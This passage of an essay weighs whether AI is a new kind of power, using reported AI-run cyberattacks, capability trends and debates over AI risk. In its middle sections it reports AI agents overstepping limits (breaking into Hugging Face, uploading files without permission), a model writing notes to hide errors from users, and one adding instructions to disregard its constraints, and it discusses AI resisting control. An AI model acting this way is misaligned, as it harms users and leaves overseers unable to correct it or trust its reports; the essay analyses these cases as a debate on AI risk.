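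But AI can carry out long tasks with very little direction. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, probably working for the Chinese state, had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Why Are Cyberattacks on the Rise?* (2026) reports that only a few of the attacks succeeded, but Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. According to Control Risks' *The agentic shift*, Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work.

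The human share that remains limits how fast such a system can work. If AI did its part instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / human share

If the human share of a job is 20%, the job can go at most five times as fast. The limit rises to ten times at 10% and a hundred times at 1%. Replacing the last few human steps can therefore matter more than replacing the first half of them. If no human steps remain, neither human speed nor anyone's refusal to take part limits the work. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that the last steps are hard to replace, because the first organisations to use Mythos and its rivals still needed skilled people to direct the models and check the results.

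People can also be present without being in control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it weeks later. Other OpenAI agents left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki that hardly anyone had edited in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

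In September OpenAI published six more cases. During development, one model wrote itself notes about hiding its errors from users. Another uploaded a file to the internet without permission so it could cite a web source. An unreleased model added instructions to its own notes to disregard its constraints. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It classed two as critical but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

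These cases show that AI systems sometimes take consequential actions that nobody asked for and that their owners may not notice, but not how often this happens. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* relays OpenAI's warning against using the cases to estimate a rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a tally by an organisation that evaluates AI, includes 24 incidents from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI and two that companies shared anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed.

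The agents also still depended on their owner. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) notes that none of them left OpenAI's network, so the company could presumably still have switched them off once it knew what they were doing. A system that acts without permission for a few weeks is worrying, but it is very different from one that could keep itself running without human engineers.

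### Improving the part that thinks

AI passes the test of trial and error more easily. A developer can change a model's design, training data or training method, measure the result and keep whatever works. But this has been true of artificial neural networks since people first built them, including the many that could do almost nothing. It is more useful to ask how much power this trial and error produces, and how fast.

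The Decoder reports in *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. These rates imply growth of about 2.8 and 5.9 times a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. In AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, Mythos completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

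Steady improvement can produce a new kind of result. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Mythos was roughly what one would expect from a larger model released later, but had crossed a threshold at which its hacking abilities became frightening. Fission also has a threshold, at k = 1, where a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. So someone arguing that AI brings a new kind of power doesn't need to find a break in the trend, but does need to say where the threshold is.

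Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that tinkering with AI systems has improved their thinking. By late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs line by line. It's no longer plausible that AI can only repeat what people have already worked out. But mathematics is unusually well suited to trial and error, because a computer can reject a bad proof with little computation, and testing it does no harm. People have to wait for real-world results to learn whether a new drug works or a new law will reduce crime. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can think well, but much weaker evidence that it can quickly change the world.

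AI could also speed up research on AI, so that each improvement helps to produce the next, as in a chain reaction. If each gain leads to a further gain k times as large, and k is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − k) times the first. That is twice the first gain at k = 0.5 and ten times at k = 0.9. If k is above 1, the gains keep growing until something such as a shortage of chips stops them.

Early measurements were mixed. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training the company's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. The same year, Joel Becker and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer over their tasks when allowed to use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed AI had sped them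 up.

Both results are now old. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and later models are far better at the same work. The trial is still a reason not to rely on what researchers say about their own productivity. Faster programming doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments also need computing power and time to run. To measure k, researchers would have to find out how much an improved model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Forecasts of runaway progress depend on both quantities, and nobody has yet measured them as directly as physicists counted neutrons in 1939.

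### AI as normal technology

The best-known case against treating AI as a new kind of power is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world through the same slow process as electricity and the internet, and that people can stay in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

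Narayanan and Kapoor start by distinguishing between inventing something, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks have even more reason to be slow, since their mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators watch them closely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's wider effects to take decades, however fast models improve in the laboratory.

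Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A highly intelligent system has little power until people connect it to money, machines or weapons, and people can refuse to do so until it has proved reliable in less important work. On this view, we can learn little about danger from the proofs in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to strengthen their defences against the harm AI might do, as they already do against hackers and disease.

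Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this view well. The British attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC thought ordinary security measures still worked. In the biology trial, skill at answering questions didn't lead to success in the laboratory. Flint should also welcome the emphasis on power.

But slow adoption doesn't protect people from those who adopt AI quickly. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval, and they were using free AI tools within months of their release. Slow adoption also doesn't help much if the trouble starts before anyone adopts the system. According to Martin, the six cases that OpenAI published in September arose largely during development and testing. A company may also connect an unreliable system to something important because its competitors have done so, a pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

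In a joint statement in late 2025 with researchers who expect much faster change, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about when such AI will arrive and how fast people will use it. Fisher and Severini see the same pattern in the wider debate, which they argue depends more on how people interpret the history of technology than on technical facts. They also argue that those who say a transformation is inevitable bear the heavier burden of proof. Flint claims only that danger is the default, which is easier to defend than inevitability.

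In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will get only one try at making a superhuman AI safe, because a mistake would kill everybody. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that technologies develop gradually. They say engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by using them, noticing what went wrong and fixing it, and that AI companies have made their models much more obedient in the same way.

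They illustrate the point with Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle stage, when they can resist control in some situations but not others. People could then observe the problems and correct them before the systems became too powerful.

Flint expects trial and error to make AI more powerful, while Barnett and colleagues expect it to make AI safer, and it can do both. If developers start with a 50% chance of a dangerous failure and halve it with each new version, the chance is below 0.05% after ten improvements. But the risk keeps falling this way only if later failures resemble earlier ones. Testing the first ten versions does not help with a problem that appears only in the eleventh, when the system has become able to hide it or act on it.

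One commenter on the post argued, roughly, that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so an argument about it has to rest partly on logic. Another doubted that human-like motives would be reassuring, since a superintelligent person with selfish aims could also be a disaster. But Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory should make some predictions that people can test before the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares did predict that training would produce unintended behaviour, but that prediction fits many theories, including ones in which companies can correct the behaviour later.

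OpenAI's disclosures support both sides. The company found many of the problems, published them and set up a system for reporting more, which is how learning from mistakes should work. But it took weeks to learn about the attack on Hugging Face, and months to find or disclose the two critical incidents. If developers release stronger models faster than they find the faults in earlier ones, they are no longer learning from their mistakes in time. OpenAI doubted that the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

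### The dilemma about novelty

A defender of Flint's argument faces a dilemma. The newer AI's power is, the less we can learn about it from earlier technologies. Every tool and weapon in history needed people to make it, use it and keep it working, so none is a good precedent for a system that doesn't. If AI is an ordinary technology, history is a good guide, but most ordinary technologies have created no existential danger.

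The earlier calculation about nuclear weapons shows how much this weakens the defender's case. Becoming certain that nuclear weapons are dangerous raised an undecided person's probability that AI is dangerous by about six percentage points, assuming that the law connecting power with risk covers AI. If the person thinks there is only an even chance that the law covers something so new, the increase shrinks to about three points.

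Sceptics who say that history can't tell us about AI can't also take comfort from thousands of harmless inventions. They have to judge AI by how it works, without starting from a low historical rate of disaster. Losing this reason for calm is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

AI may be new in some ways and ordinary in others, as the atomic bomb was. The bomb relied on new physics, but governments owned it, competed over it and negotiated about it as they had with battleships. History was therefore quite useful for predicting the arms race, though not the explosion itself. Similarly, the history of rivalry between states may be a good guide to whether governments will rush to build powerful AI, even if it can't help predict what the AI will do.

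A general law could do better still, because laws can apply to things nobody has seen before. Physicists calculated the energy of fission from laws they had established without any bombs. They could trust the result because they knew why those laws held, whereas we can't tell from an upward trend alone why it has held. So whether premise 4 escapes the dilemma depends on whether there is a reason for it that also applies to AI.

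In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Nielsen quotes at length, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technological power is dangerous in itself, because useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate. In the past, he said, people could absorb faster change by spreading its effects over a larger area, but by 1955 some of those effects covered the whole Earth and could not be spread any further.

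This explanation fits the record better than Flint's graph does. It explains why armies could adapt to machine guns by spreading out while cities can't do the same against nuclear weapons, and why existential risk might have stayed low for millennia and then jumped. It also applies to AI without assuming that AI is dangerous. A model that helps the people who repair software find flaws can also help thieves find them, and anybody with an internet connection can use it. Von Neumann still expected people to come through "after varying amounts of trouble", as they had before.

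So a general law about power can avoid the dilemma, but only for some kinds of AI. Von Neumann's reasoning concerns power that people hold and may misuse, so it covers AI used as a tool, however new the tool is. It supports the claim that such AI will increase the danger, but doesn't show by how much. It doesn't cover a system that no longer needs people, because the danger then depends on what the system does when nobody is directing it. For that case, a defender needs an account of how such systems would behave, such as the argument from misaligned goals or the one by Kulveit and colleagues, although Flint's argument was meant to work without such an account.
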